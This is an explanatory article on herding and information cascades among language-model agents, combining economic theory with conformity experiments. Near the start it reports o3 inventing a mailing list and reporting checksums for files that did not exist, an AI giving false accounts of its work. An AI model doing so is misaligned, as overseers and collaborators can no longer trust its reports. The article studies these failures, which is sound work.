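# Herding and imitation among AI agents

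## What herding is and how an information cascade forms

Herding among AI agents happens when agents running on language models make a choice because they have seen other agents make it. Copying often helps, since a peer may know something useful, but it can also spread one agent's mistake through a whole group. A small example occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several language models each have a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. In June 2025, four of these agents were planning a story reading in San Francisco. One of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a mailing list of 93 people and told another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, according to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment. Several people told them repeatedly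 that the list had never existed, but by then it was in the agents' memory files. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, o3 even reported checksums, a kind of digital fingerprint, for files that did not exist.

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as answering, voting, trading or writing code, often over many steps. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents whose outputs become inputs to one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes this as creating self-reinforcing feedback loops. Agents in a debate read each other's answers, sometimes with the reasoning attached. Agents may also see a tally in a voting system, a popularity count on a download page, or only a price in a market. Agents on a common project leave files, notes and chat messages for one another, as they did in the Village. A count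 or a price gives almost no clue why other agents chose as they did, whereas a chat message can explain its author's reasons.

Agents can make the same choice for several reasons. In herding, an agent makes a choice because it has seen others make it. In correlated choice, agents choose the same thing without copying each other, because they share a model, a prompt or a source. In collusion, agents coordinate, openly or tacitly, for a joint gain that usually leaves someone else worse off.

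Agents' correlated choices can easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a test in which agents drew on a shared feed of evidence. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. Adding voters or a reviewer does little to prevent such errors if everyone starts from the same misleading selection of facts.

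An agent may follow its peers for good or bad reasons. The usual distinction comes from the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who in 1955 separated informational from normative influence. Informational influence means following others because their choices are evidence about what is correct. Normative influence means following them more than that evidence justifies, as people do to gain approval. Many took Solomon Asch's experiments on judging line lengths to show normative influence. For AI agents, the term describes only behaviour and leaves open whether a language model has anything like a wish for approval.

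It can be hard to tell from outside why an agent follows its peers. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, a controlled study from 2026, gave the receiving agent enough evidence to answer correctly and varied only the message from a peer. Agents shifted towards the peer's specific wrong answer. In some of their step-by-step reasoning, they cited the correct evidence and then adopted the peer's conclusion. The study doesn't settle the cause, since an agent might do this because it thinks the peer is better informed, but it does show that agents can have good evidence and fail to use it.

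### A line of agents choosing in turn

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out independently how sensible use of other people's choices can lead a whole population astray. These economists needed only informational influence for the argument. The simplest version has four rules:

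1. There are two options, A and B. One of them is right, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the right one.
2. Each agent holds a private signal, a piece of evidence that no other agent sees. It points to the right option with probability q, which is greater than one half. One agent's signal being wrong makes no other signal more likely to be wrong.
3. The agents choose one after another. Each sees all the earlier choices but none of the signals behind them.
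4. Each agent takes the option that is more probably right given everything it knows. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

For an AI agent, the private signal might be a document that only it has retrieved or a test that only it has run.

The first agent has only its own signal and follows it, so its choice reveals that signal to everyone else. The second agent's choice also reveals its signal. If that signal agrees with the first, the agent makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the agent follows its own.

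Suppose the first two agents both chose A. The third agent can infer that both had signals for A. Even if its own signal points to B, the count is two to one for A, so it chooses A whatever its signal. Its choice therefore gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, so it also chooses A, and so does every agent after it. This is an information cascade, in which each new agent makes the same choice whatever its own evidence. Had the first two agents disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and the third agent would have followed its own. Agents act on their own signals until one option leads by two, which starts a cascade.

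By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds on the option it supports by q/(1 − q). With q = 0.7, that factor is 7/3. If A leads by two signals, its odds are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, a probability of about 84.5%. A private signal for B cuts those odds to 7 to 3, so the agent holding it should still choose A, which is right with probability 0.7.

To find how often the group settles on the wrong option, take the agents two at a time, starting from an even count. Both signals are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they split and the count returns to even. Splits only postpone the outcome, so the chance of a wrong cascade is

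0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%.

Each pair of agents has a 0.58 probability of starting a cascade, so on average a cascade starts after about 1.7 pairs (1/0.58), or about 3.4 agents. A line of a thousand agents ends up no more accurate than the first few.

If eleven agents, each with a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, choose without seeing one another and then take a majority vote, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Five independent voters would be right 83.7% of the time, so the cascade, however long, performs only slightly better than a committee of five. The vote's accuracy depends on the agents being independent. Eleven copies of one model that share the same blind spots do not supply eleven separate signals, and imitation can remove what independence there was. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of when groups of models beat repeated sampling from one, includes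 a proof that under peer imitation the accuracy of a vote over many agents falls towards that of a single draw, which would be 70% in this example.

The tie-breaking rule affects how often a wrong cascade forms. Bikhchandani and colleagues had agents toss a coin when their evidence was evenly balanced. The second agent may then agree with the first by chance, and the third cannot tell whether it did. At q = 0.7, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% under the rule above. The 25% rate is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of agents acting alone. Banerjee had agents with balanced evidence follow their own signal, to keep herding to a minimum.

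Banerjee's full model also differs in its choices. It has a continuous range of options, of which only one pays. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and the signal is right with probability β; otherwise it is noise. People without a signal imitate someone. Once two people have chosen the same option, later arrivals generally join them, unless their own signal matches an option that somebody has already chosen. The probability that nobody ever picks the paying option is

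(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)],

however large the population. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.7 this is about 18%. If the same people chose without looking at one another, a large population would almost certainly contain some who found it.

### Rational for each member, poor for the group

Every agent in the model reasons correctly. An agent that arrives after a cascade has begun is right 84.5% of the time if it follows the cascade, compared with 70% if it follows its own signal. But later agents are worse off because they never learn what signals the followers received.

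Banerjee illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone has chosen, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 hold signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first, so she relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All 100 eat at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that the second diner's choice does to the others a "herd externality".

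A group can therefore gain from seeing less. Banerjee shows that a large enough population may do better if the first few people must choose without observing anyone. In the worked example, if the first eleven agents chose blind, the majority choice seen by the twelfth would be right about 92% of the time. The early agents are worse off because they cannot learn from each other. Showing the signals themselves would help more, because the pool of evidence would keep growing and a long enough line of agents would almost surely settle on the right option.

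Agents need not see the full sequence of choices for a cascade to form. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the difference between the numbers of adoptions and rejections works just as well, so a popularity count alone can sustain a cascade. The coarseness of the choices matters more. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain that cascades do not arise where actions respond to every small change in private evidence. An agent that reports "62% likely" reveals more of its evidence than one that votes yes, so later agents can keep learning from it.

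The model also assumes that agents always take the likelier option. Srivathsan, Cranefield and Pitt (2021), in *A Bayesian model of information cascades*, simulated lines of 100 agents that instead chose each option with a probability set by the evidence. Cascades still occurred when signals were right 80% or 90% of the time. With weaker signals, the agents often showed only a growing tendency to choose one option. Language models usually generate answers by random sampling, so the textbook model may overstate how firmly a line of them settles on one option.

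### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can overturn it. If A leads by two and every later agent sees one new public report that favours B and is as reliable as a private signal, the lead falls to one. The next agent with a signal for B then finds the evidence balanced and follows that signal, so choices carry information again. This holds whether ten agents or ten thousand had joined the cascade, because only the first few choices were informative.

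At q = 0.7, one such report turns a wrong cascade into a right one about 59% of the time. If the cascade was right and the report misleading, the group ends up wrong only about 5% of the time. These rates differ because later private signals mostly favour the truth once they affect decisions again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public news when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without news, the chance of being in the right cascade by the thousandth person was 81%. An average of one news release per thousand people raised it to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%.

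Information cascades are brittle, whereas other sources of uniform behaviour, such as punishment of deviants or a preference for conformity, grow stronger as the crowd grows.

Stronger private signals make wrong cascades rarer and start cascades sooner, as the same calculation shows for other values of q:

| Accuracy of each signal (q) | Chance of a wrong cascade | Average number of agents before it starts | Chance that a majority of 11 independent agents is wrong |
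|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.8% | 3.8 | 24.7% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.03% |

As q rises, the independent vote improves much faster than the cascade. At q = 0.6 the cascade is wrong about a quarter more often than the vote, and at q = 0.9 about forty times as often. Better agents make fewer collective errors, but sequential copying wastes a larger share of what they know.

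It also matters which agent has the strongest signal. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The second agent should defer to the first even when its own signal disagrees, and so should all the rest. The group is then right 71% of the time, well below the 84.5% it would have reached with equal signals. The 2021 survey mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority.

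A well-informed agent late in the line can break a cascade. At q = 0.7, it will do so if its signal is right more than 84.5% of the time, because its own evidence then outweighs the lead of two. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that wrong herds do not last if there is always some chance that an agent with a very strong signal will turn up.

### Counting copies as evidence

So far we have assumed that every agent knows which earlier choices carried information, which is a strong assumption. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, examine agents who think each predecessor acted on private evidence alone, when predecessors were also watching others. If 100 diners walk into restaurant A one after another, a naive observer infers 100 signals in its favour, while a fully rational observer infers two.

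In the two-option model, naive agents make the same choices as rational ones and are wrong equally often, but they become much more confident. After ten identical choices at q = 0.7, a rational observer still puts the chance that the group is right at 84.5%, while a naive observer, who multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times, puts it at about 99.98%. Naive agents' cascades also lack the brittleness of rational ones. One contrary public report is enough to make a rational agent consult its own signal again, but a naive agent facing those ten choices needs nine, and each further follower raises that number.

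In Eyster and Rabin's main case, signals vary in strength and each agent's action reveals exactly how confident it is, so rational agents would always find the truth. The second agent's stated belief already includes the first agent's signal. A naive third agent treats the two beliefs as separate evidence and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. A few misleading early signals can therefore outweigh any number of good ones later. In simulations of their main example, naive groups became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) has since closed a gap in one of the proofs without changing its conclusion.

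Naive agents can do worse, on average, than if they had seen nobody, which never happens to rational agents in the basic theory. A follow-up paper, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, shows that a rational learner should imitate, on net, at most one person in any connected group, because people who copy the same sources end up with correlated beliefs. Real people seem to be a mixture of rational and naive. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker asked participants to estimate the sum of everyone's signals so far, and showed them all earlier estimates. The right method was to add one's own signal to the latest estimate. In the version where participants took turns one at a time, 75% did so and the other 25% counted information more than once, which did only mild damage.

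An agent can also mistake its own opinion for someone else's. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy, Namvar Gharehshiran and Hamdi, 2014) calls this "data incest" and gives the example of a diner who posts a poor review. A second diner reads it, visits the restaurant and posts a poor review as well. The first diner sees the new review, takes it as confirmation and posts another. Such loops can easily form in multi-agent systems, because agents write notes that they or other agents read later. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how repeated summarising leaves only the conclusion, which the next agent takes as fact. The mailing list that o3 invented in the AI Village spread in much this way. Several memory files mentioned it, and every mention traced back to o3.

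Some language models treat repetition of a claim as further evidence for it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models as judges of 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three reprints of that report. For phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so repetition could raise its rate only slightly. The models read news reports and did not see their peers' choices, so the experiment isolates the error of counting copies as separate evidence and does not show herding itself.

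Reports from one source are not always copies, so the obvious remedy of telling agents to count each source once can make their estimates less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated that three agreeing reports from a single source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and exactly one only at full correlation. They then gave models the count-once instruction in cases where the errors were unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their probability estimates moved further from the exact answer because the instruction made them discard good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy in those cases, but gained about as much when the reports were true copies.

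## Language models in the urn experiment: own evidence against others' choices

Economists can test the cascade model on people in a laboratory, where they can set how reliable each private signal is. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, did this with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a". A hidden die throw selected the urn. Six people took turns guessing which urn it was, earning $2 for a right answer. Before guessing, each person privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, with replacement, and heard the earlier guesses but not the results of the earlier draws. The drawn ball matched the urn's majority label two times out of three, so q in the model was 0.667.

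Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one rational, but people might have been following a simpler rule than Bayes'. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this experimentally in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found little sign of Bayesian updating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that when contradicting their own signal would have been the better choice, players usually didn't do it. The average player gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so. The textbook cascade starts when the third person in the urn experiment hears two guesses for one urn, draws a ball that favours the other, and follows the guesses. If the two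 guesses reflect two draws, the odds that her own signal is wrong are exactly 2 to 1, the point at which Weizsäcker's average player was undecided.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that people in these experiments generally copy too little, but that the bias is milder than Weizsäcker had reported. They used largely the same data, 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, but took the true reliability of the signals where Weizsäcker had estimated it from the recorded draws. People abandoned their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time and earned 87% of what they could have. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

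### Nine models in three stories

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) replaced the urns with stories and tested nine language models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical story, a patient is equally likely to have appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The model receives one symptom, vomiting or abdominal pain, which points to the right disease 66.7% of the time. It then reads the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, each also right 66.7% of the time, and gives its own diagnosis with a confidence from 50 to 100. The signals were right 55% of the time in a legal story about acquittal or conviction, and 70% of the time in an investment story about a startup. Each model completed the 52 trials for each story three times.

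The advisers were scripted peers, some labelled human and some AI. Their stated accuracy was what each would achieve "in the absence of other information", so a Bayesian can treat each adviser as a separate signal. At an accuracy of q = 0.667, each signal doubles the odds on the disease it supports. If two signals favour appendicitis and one opposes it, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If the model's symptom and one adviser agree, the odds are 4 to 1, or 0.80, and a second agreeing adviser raises them to 8 to 1, or 0.89.

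The models usually chose the likelier option. In the medical story, they did so in 94% of trials when that option's probability was 0.67, 99% when it was 0.80 and all trials when it was 0.89. Their confidence also rose, from 66% to 77% to 86%. Informational influence predicts this pattern. The 94% isn't directly comparable with the 60% for people, because it includes trials in which the model's own symptom pointed to the likelier option, and people also do well in those.

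An earlier experiment with GPT-4 had relied on the model's own explanations of why it followed others, and such explanations may only echo the scientific texts in its training data. The 2025 study estimated decision weights instead. A decision weight measures how far a piece of evidence moves an answer, compared with how far Bayes' rule says it should. The method works with log-odds, on which independent signals simply add up:

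log-odds of the answer = w(own) × own signal + w(adviser) × sum of the advisers' signals

Each signal counts as ln(q/(1 − q)), with a plus or minus sign according to the option it supports. A Bayesian gives every piece of evidence a weight of 1. Evidence with a weight of 0.5 moves the answer half as far as it should, and evidence with a weight of 2 moves it twice as far.

| Story | Stated accuracy of every signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on each adviser | Accuracy that would justify the adviser's weight | Own signal followed when the evidence was balanced |
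|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% | 61% |

In the medical and investment stories, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. In the legal story, where every signal was barely more accurate than chance, they gave advisers about one and a half times the proper weight and nearly twice the weight they gave their own signal. In all three stories, they gave almost the same weight to advisers labelled human as to those labelled AI.

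The weight of 1.55 reflects a small difference in behaviour. A Bayesian would give the same weight to advisers who were right 58% of the time instead of 55%. When a model's own legal signal and two advisers all agreed, the correct confidence was 65% and the models' average was 68%. In the investment story, the correct confidence for the same agreement was 93% and the models' average was 87%, a larger error in percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point of confidence equals about a fifth of a legal signal, so rounding up slightly can produce a large weight.

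The medical weights are less consistent with the raw answers. When a symptom and two clinicians agree, the weights imply a confidence of about 79%, but the models' average was 86%, close to the Bayesian 89%. The true underweighting in the medical scenario may therefore be slight.

Even modest overweighting of peers could matter when agents choose in sequence, because it can change when copying starts. With a weight of 1.55 on an adviser's choice and 0.81 on the agent's own signal, one adviser outweighs the signal. If agents acted strictly on those weights, everyone would copy the first agent. With signals that are right 55% of the time (q = 0.55), the group would then also be right 55% of the time, compared with about 60% for a cascade under the textbook rule. The models in the study were less consistent than this. In the legal story, they still followed their own signal in 40% of trials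 with balanced evidence, where either choice was equally good.

### Is the extra weight social?

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets the legal result as a sign of normative influence. In this interpretation, models weigh evidence analytically when it is fairly reliable and rely on the crowd when it is not, as some psychologists believe people do. The study counts any weight above 1 on peers as normative-like, which fits the definition of the term but doesn't show that the excess has a social cause.

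Each level of reliability appeared in only one story, so the legal result could come from the 55% reliability or from the legal setting. Lawyers' opinions may carry particular authority in models' training text. The private signals in the legal story were also odd: "lack of direct evidence" favoured acquittal and "presence of circumstantial evidence" favoured conviction. A model might reasonably treat both signals as weak evidence and rely on the experts, who had presumably read the file.

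The other two stories suggest that wording matters. Their signals were almost equally reliable, at 66.7% and 70%, yet the weight on the model's own signal rose from 0.57 to 0.85, and the model went from weighting advisers slightly more than its own evidence to weighting them clearly less. A difference of about three percentage points in reliability seems too small to explain these changes alone. Confidence also rose most steeply with the evidence in the legal story, less steeply in the investment story and least steeply in the medical one, which doesn't match the order of reliability. The paper attributes this pattern to sensitivity to the particular task and allows that wording may explain it, but doesn't apply the same caution to the normative reading.

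Simply counting advisers' votes would also produce much of the pattern. An agent that treated every adviser as 61% accurate, whatever the prompt said, would show a weight on advisers of 2.2 in the legal story, 0.65 in the medical one and 0.53 in the investment one. It would seem to defer to the crowd under uncertainty, but it would only be ignoring the stated accuracy. The models did respond to that figure, but too little, which puts them between this agent and a Bayesian. Counting alone can't explain why they underweighted their own signal in the legal story, because an agent that also ignored the accuracy of its own signal would overweight it there. An agent that counted the advisers' votes and treated its own signal as background information would fit better.

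A cleaner experiment would use every level of reliability in every story and, in some trials, replace the advisers with impersonal sources of the same accuracy, such as laboratory tests. If the models gave the laboratory tests the same excess weight, the cause would not be social.

That second comparison has a close human precedent. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, gave some participants signals that were right 18 times out of 21 and let them watch people whose signals were right 14 times out of 21. These participants should always have followed their own signal. On average they went with the crowd once guesses against their signal outnumbered guesses for it by at least four, and they would have earned more if they had seen no one else's guesses. In a second experiment, participants saw other people's signals instead of their guesses, so they had no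 choices to imitate, but they still gave up their own strong signal too readily. Part of the excess herding therefore came from misusing evidence.

The same experiments suggest that the legal result is unlike human behaviour. When March and Ziegelmeyer gave people weak signals, right 12 times out of 21 (57%), people followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong. The nine models, by contrast, leaned towards their peers where signals were weakest. The people's peers were better informed than they were, while the models' advisers were as unreliable as the models' own evidence. That difference should have made the people copy more, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that the models reproduce a human response to uncertainty.

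### How much agreement it takes to start a herd

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) found agents more reluctant to join a herd than the theory predicts. The agents, all running on LG's EXAONE Deep 32B, decided in turn whether to buy a new car. Each saw the earlier decisions and a private message about the car, and reported its belief that the car was good. Agents changed their beliefs less than they should have under Bayes' rule when the message agreed with what they already believed, and more when it disagreed. They therefore needed stronger evidence from the earlier decisions before they ignored their own messages.

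In the textbook case with q = 0.7, a contrary signal lowers a Bayesian's belief only from 84.5% to 70%. An agent that gave the signal twice its proper weight would drop to 50% and might well follow the signal. In a sample run with a bad car, a Bayesian observer's belief that the car was good fell quickly towards zero. The agents' belief fell more slowly, because each stray positive message pulled it back up.

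Arghal and colleagues also checked that the model acted on the beliefs it reported. It overwhelmingly bought when its stated belief was above 50%, and it paid for a bet on the car mostly when the price was below that belief. However, this evidence is narrower than the general claim because it comes from one model and one story, and the main measurement is how a new message changes an existing belief, whatever the source of that belief. An agent that overreacts to surprises does not necessarily distrust its peers. The presentation may also matter, since the private signal was a paragraph of up to 100 words written for that buyer, while the peers' choices appeared only as a list of purchases and refusals. In the three-story study, both kinds of evidence were short statements with a percentage attached.

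The car experiment was part of a study of how someone who controls the private messages could steer a group. An agent ignores its message when the public belief outweighs it, and a seller who wants everyone to buy can exploit this without lying. When the public belief in the car is almost strong enough to outweigh the messages, the seller makes them slightly vaguer. The agents then follow the earlier buyers, and their purchases no longer reveal anything about their messages. In simulations with a bad car, such sellers reduced buyers' total welfare by 40% to 50%.

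Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that a sequence of agents that do follow Bayes' rule enters an information cascade, and so herds, after a finite number of turns with probability 1. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible states, signals and actions. As in the basic model, signals are private and actions are public. The result also holds if each agent shares its signal with a fixed number of successors, who then disregard its action. A corollary covers chains in which each agent receives only a text that the previous agent wrote.

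The proof uses the fact that the expected value of the public belief after the next choice equals its present value. A bounded quantity with this property must eventually settle. With a finite set of signals, an informative choice moves the belief by a definite step, so the belief can't settle while choices remain informative. Before it reaches certainty, it becomes too strong for any single signal to overturn. If signals are right 80% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, that happens once the public belief in either option passes 80%. Jain and Krishnamurthy show an example in which agents using the model Mixtral, with signals of that accuracy, judged whether a user was spreading hate speech. In one of the two runs they plot, the agents settled on the wrong answer.

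In this design, the language model only reads the text and turns it into a signal. A separate program applies Bayes' rule and chooses the action, so the theorem doesn't depend on how a language model weighs its peers' choices. The theorem may not apply to agents that read one another's choices directly. If they overreact to contrary evidence strongly enough, a surprising signal can always change their choice, so no herd is permanent.

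## A wrong majority in question answering

The urn experiments gave people weak evidence, so following others was often sensible. In the 1950s Solomon Asch gave people almost perfect evidence and had others contradict it. Seven to nine male students looked at a line on a card and took turns saying aloud which of three other lines had the same length. All but one worked for Asch, and the real participant answered last or next to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all named the same wrong line.

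People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Against a unanimous majority, participants gave the wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials (32% in Asch's first series and 37% in a later one with 123 people). About a quarter of them never gave in. A single opponent produced errors 3.6% of the time, two produced 13.6% and three 31.8%, and further opponents added little. One ally who named the right line cut the rate from 32% to 5.5%. A dissenter whose answer was even more wrong than the majority's still cut it to about 9%. That dissenter gave no evidence for the right line, which suggests that much of the pressure came from unanimity itself. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had come to doubt their own eyes, and others said they had seen the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out.

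Experiments with language models use the same structure. A model answers a question alone, then reads the answers of several scripted peers and answers again. The questions are usually much harder than Asch's, and it is reasonable for a model that gets half of them wrong to give weight to its peers' answers.

### BenchForm: peers with a track record

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language comprehension. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, under five protocols:

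- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six peers give the right answer before the model does.
- Wrong Guidance: six peers give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the peers are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
- Doubt: the peers are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last one.

As in Asch's experiments, nobody tells the model which answers were right. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone but wrongly under the protocol.

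Across the largest model from each of five series, Wrong Guidance turned an average of 23.5% of right answers into wrong ones, ranging from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. Small models did much worse. Qwen2 7B lost 95.3% of its right answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2 72B. Trust raised the average for the large models to 31.3%, and four of the five erred more often than they had under Wrong Guidance. Informational influence predicts this increase, because peers with a good record are better evidence.

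Doubt produced the highest rate, 47.2%, which Weng and colleagues also count as conformity. In the last round of Doubt, however, the peers give the right answer, the same one the model gave alone. A model that answers wrongly there is disagreeing with the group, so the rate measures distrust of the peers, which may be reasonable after they have been wrong several times in a row.

Longer interaction strengthened both effects. As the number of earlier rounds rose from one to five, Llama 3 70B's error rate rose from 33.9% to 44.4% under Trust and from about 62% to 69.9% under Doubt. The number of agreeing peers mattered more. Under Doubt, the same model's error rate was 32.6% when three of the six peers agreed and 69.9% when all six did. It jumped sharply between five and six, which resembles Asch's finding that a single ally reduces conformity. But Qwen2 72B's error rate rose from about 30%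 to about 40% when one peer dissented.

### Harmful and beneficial revision

Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't show whether peers help it. Suppose an agent answers a share *a* of questions correctly on its own. After seeing its peers, it loses a share *h* of its right answers (harmful revision) and corrects a share *b* of its wrong ones (beneficial revision). Its accuracy changes by

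(1 − a)b − ah.

An agent that copies more can end up more accurate than one that copies less. For example, an agent might answer 80% of questions correctly on its own. If copying corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones, these changes affect 18% of questions and raise its accuracy by two percentage points. If copying instead corrects a tenth of its wrong answers and spoils a twentieth of its right ones, the changes affect only 6% of questions but lower its accuracy by two points.

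*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of revision in one experiment. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions on science, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and other subjects. Each model then read one-line answers, given without reasons, from six named peers and answered again with its own first answer still in view. In the mixed condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the unanimous conditions, all six chose the right answer or all six chose the same wrong one.

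| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all six wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

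Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, models changed right answers to wrong ones 47.3 percentage points more often than when peers' answers were mixed. When peers unanimously gave the right answer, models corrected their wrong answers only 18.8 points more often than with mixed peers.

Gemma's results show that the rate of switching reveals little about whether a model adopts its peers' answer. When all six peers were right, Gemma changed its answer in 30.6% of cases, compared with 13.2% when they were split. But it corrected only 5% of its wrong answers, so more than four in five of its changes when the peers were right ended on a wrong answer.

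The size of the asymmetry depends heavily on the mixed condition, in which the right answer already has the most votes. On a four-option question, it gets three votes and each wrong answer gets one. Six votes for the right answer widen its lead by four, while six votes for one wrong answer shift the margin by eight, so the wrong majority is a much larger change from the baseline. Beneficial revision also had less room to rise. Qwen corrected 55.6% of its wrong answers with mixed peers, so it could gain at most 44.4 points, and it gained 42.6. It almost always followed unanimous peers, right or wrong. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with a larger rise in beneficial revision than in harmful revision.

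Qu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the gap. A bare answer may make a model doubt itself without helping it solve a problem it got wrong, and the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. The raw rates in BenchForm show the opposite pattern. In six of the seven Llama and Qwen models for which Weng and colleagues list both figures, the share of wrong answers corrected under Correct Guidance exceeded the share of right answers lost under Wrong Guidance. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 29.0% and 10.0%. The asymmetry found in certain small models, measured from a particular baseline, may therefore not hold for larger ones.

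Even where the asymmetry holds, the peers' accuracy matters more. Suppose six unanimous peers are right with probability *p*, their errors are unrelated to the agent's, and the agent keeps its right answers when they agree with it. If harmful and beneficial revision were equally likely, the peers would help whenever they were more accurate than the agent. At the rates Qu and colleagues found, an agent that is right 50% of the time needs peers that are right more than 55% of the time to benefit. An agent that is right 70% of the time needs peers above 74%, and one that is right 90% of the time needs peers above about 92%. The asymmetry therefore raises the required accuracy by only two to five percentage points, and a good agent loses from listening to poor peers mainly because it has more right answers to lose.

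A wrong majority also makes existing errors more alike. When all six peers chose the same wrong answer, models that were initially wrong switched to it 56.8% of the time. With mixed peers, they switched to a different wrong answer 20.7% of the time. When errors gather on one option, that option can win a later vote in which scattered errors would tend to cancel out.

Even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, leaving no answer to copy, the models changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral and Llama each changed about 44%. Part of what looks like peer influence may therefore come from being asked the same question again, or from taking the peers' uncertainty as a sign that the question is hard.

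Qu and colleagues also labelled some peers with titles such as "team leader" or "research director". With mixed peers, one such label raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. With unanimous peers, it raised both by two to three percentage points. Another test increased the number of titled peers from one to five, while the remaining peers always backed a different answer. Models switched to the titled peers' answer more often as that number rose, by about 30 points when the answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each additional titled peer also added a vote for that answer, so the increase combines the effects of authority and majority size. The single-label results suggest that the titles themselves had little effect.

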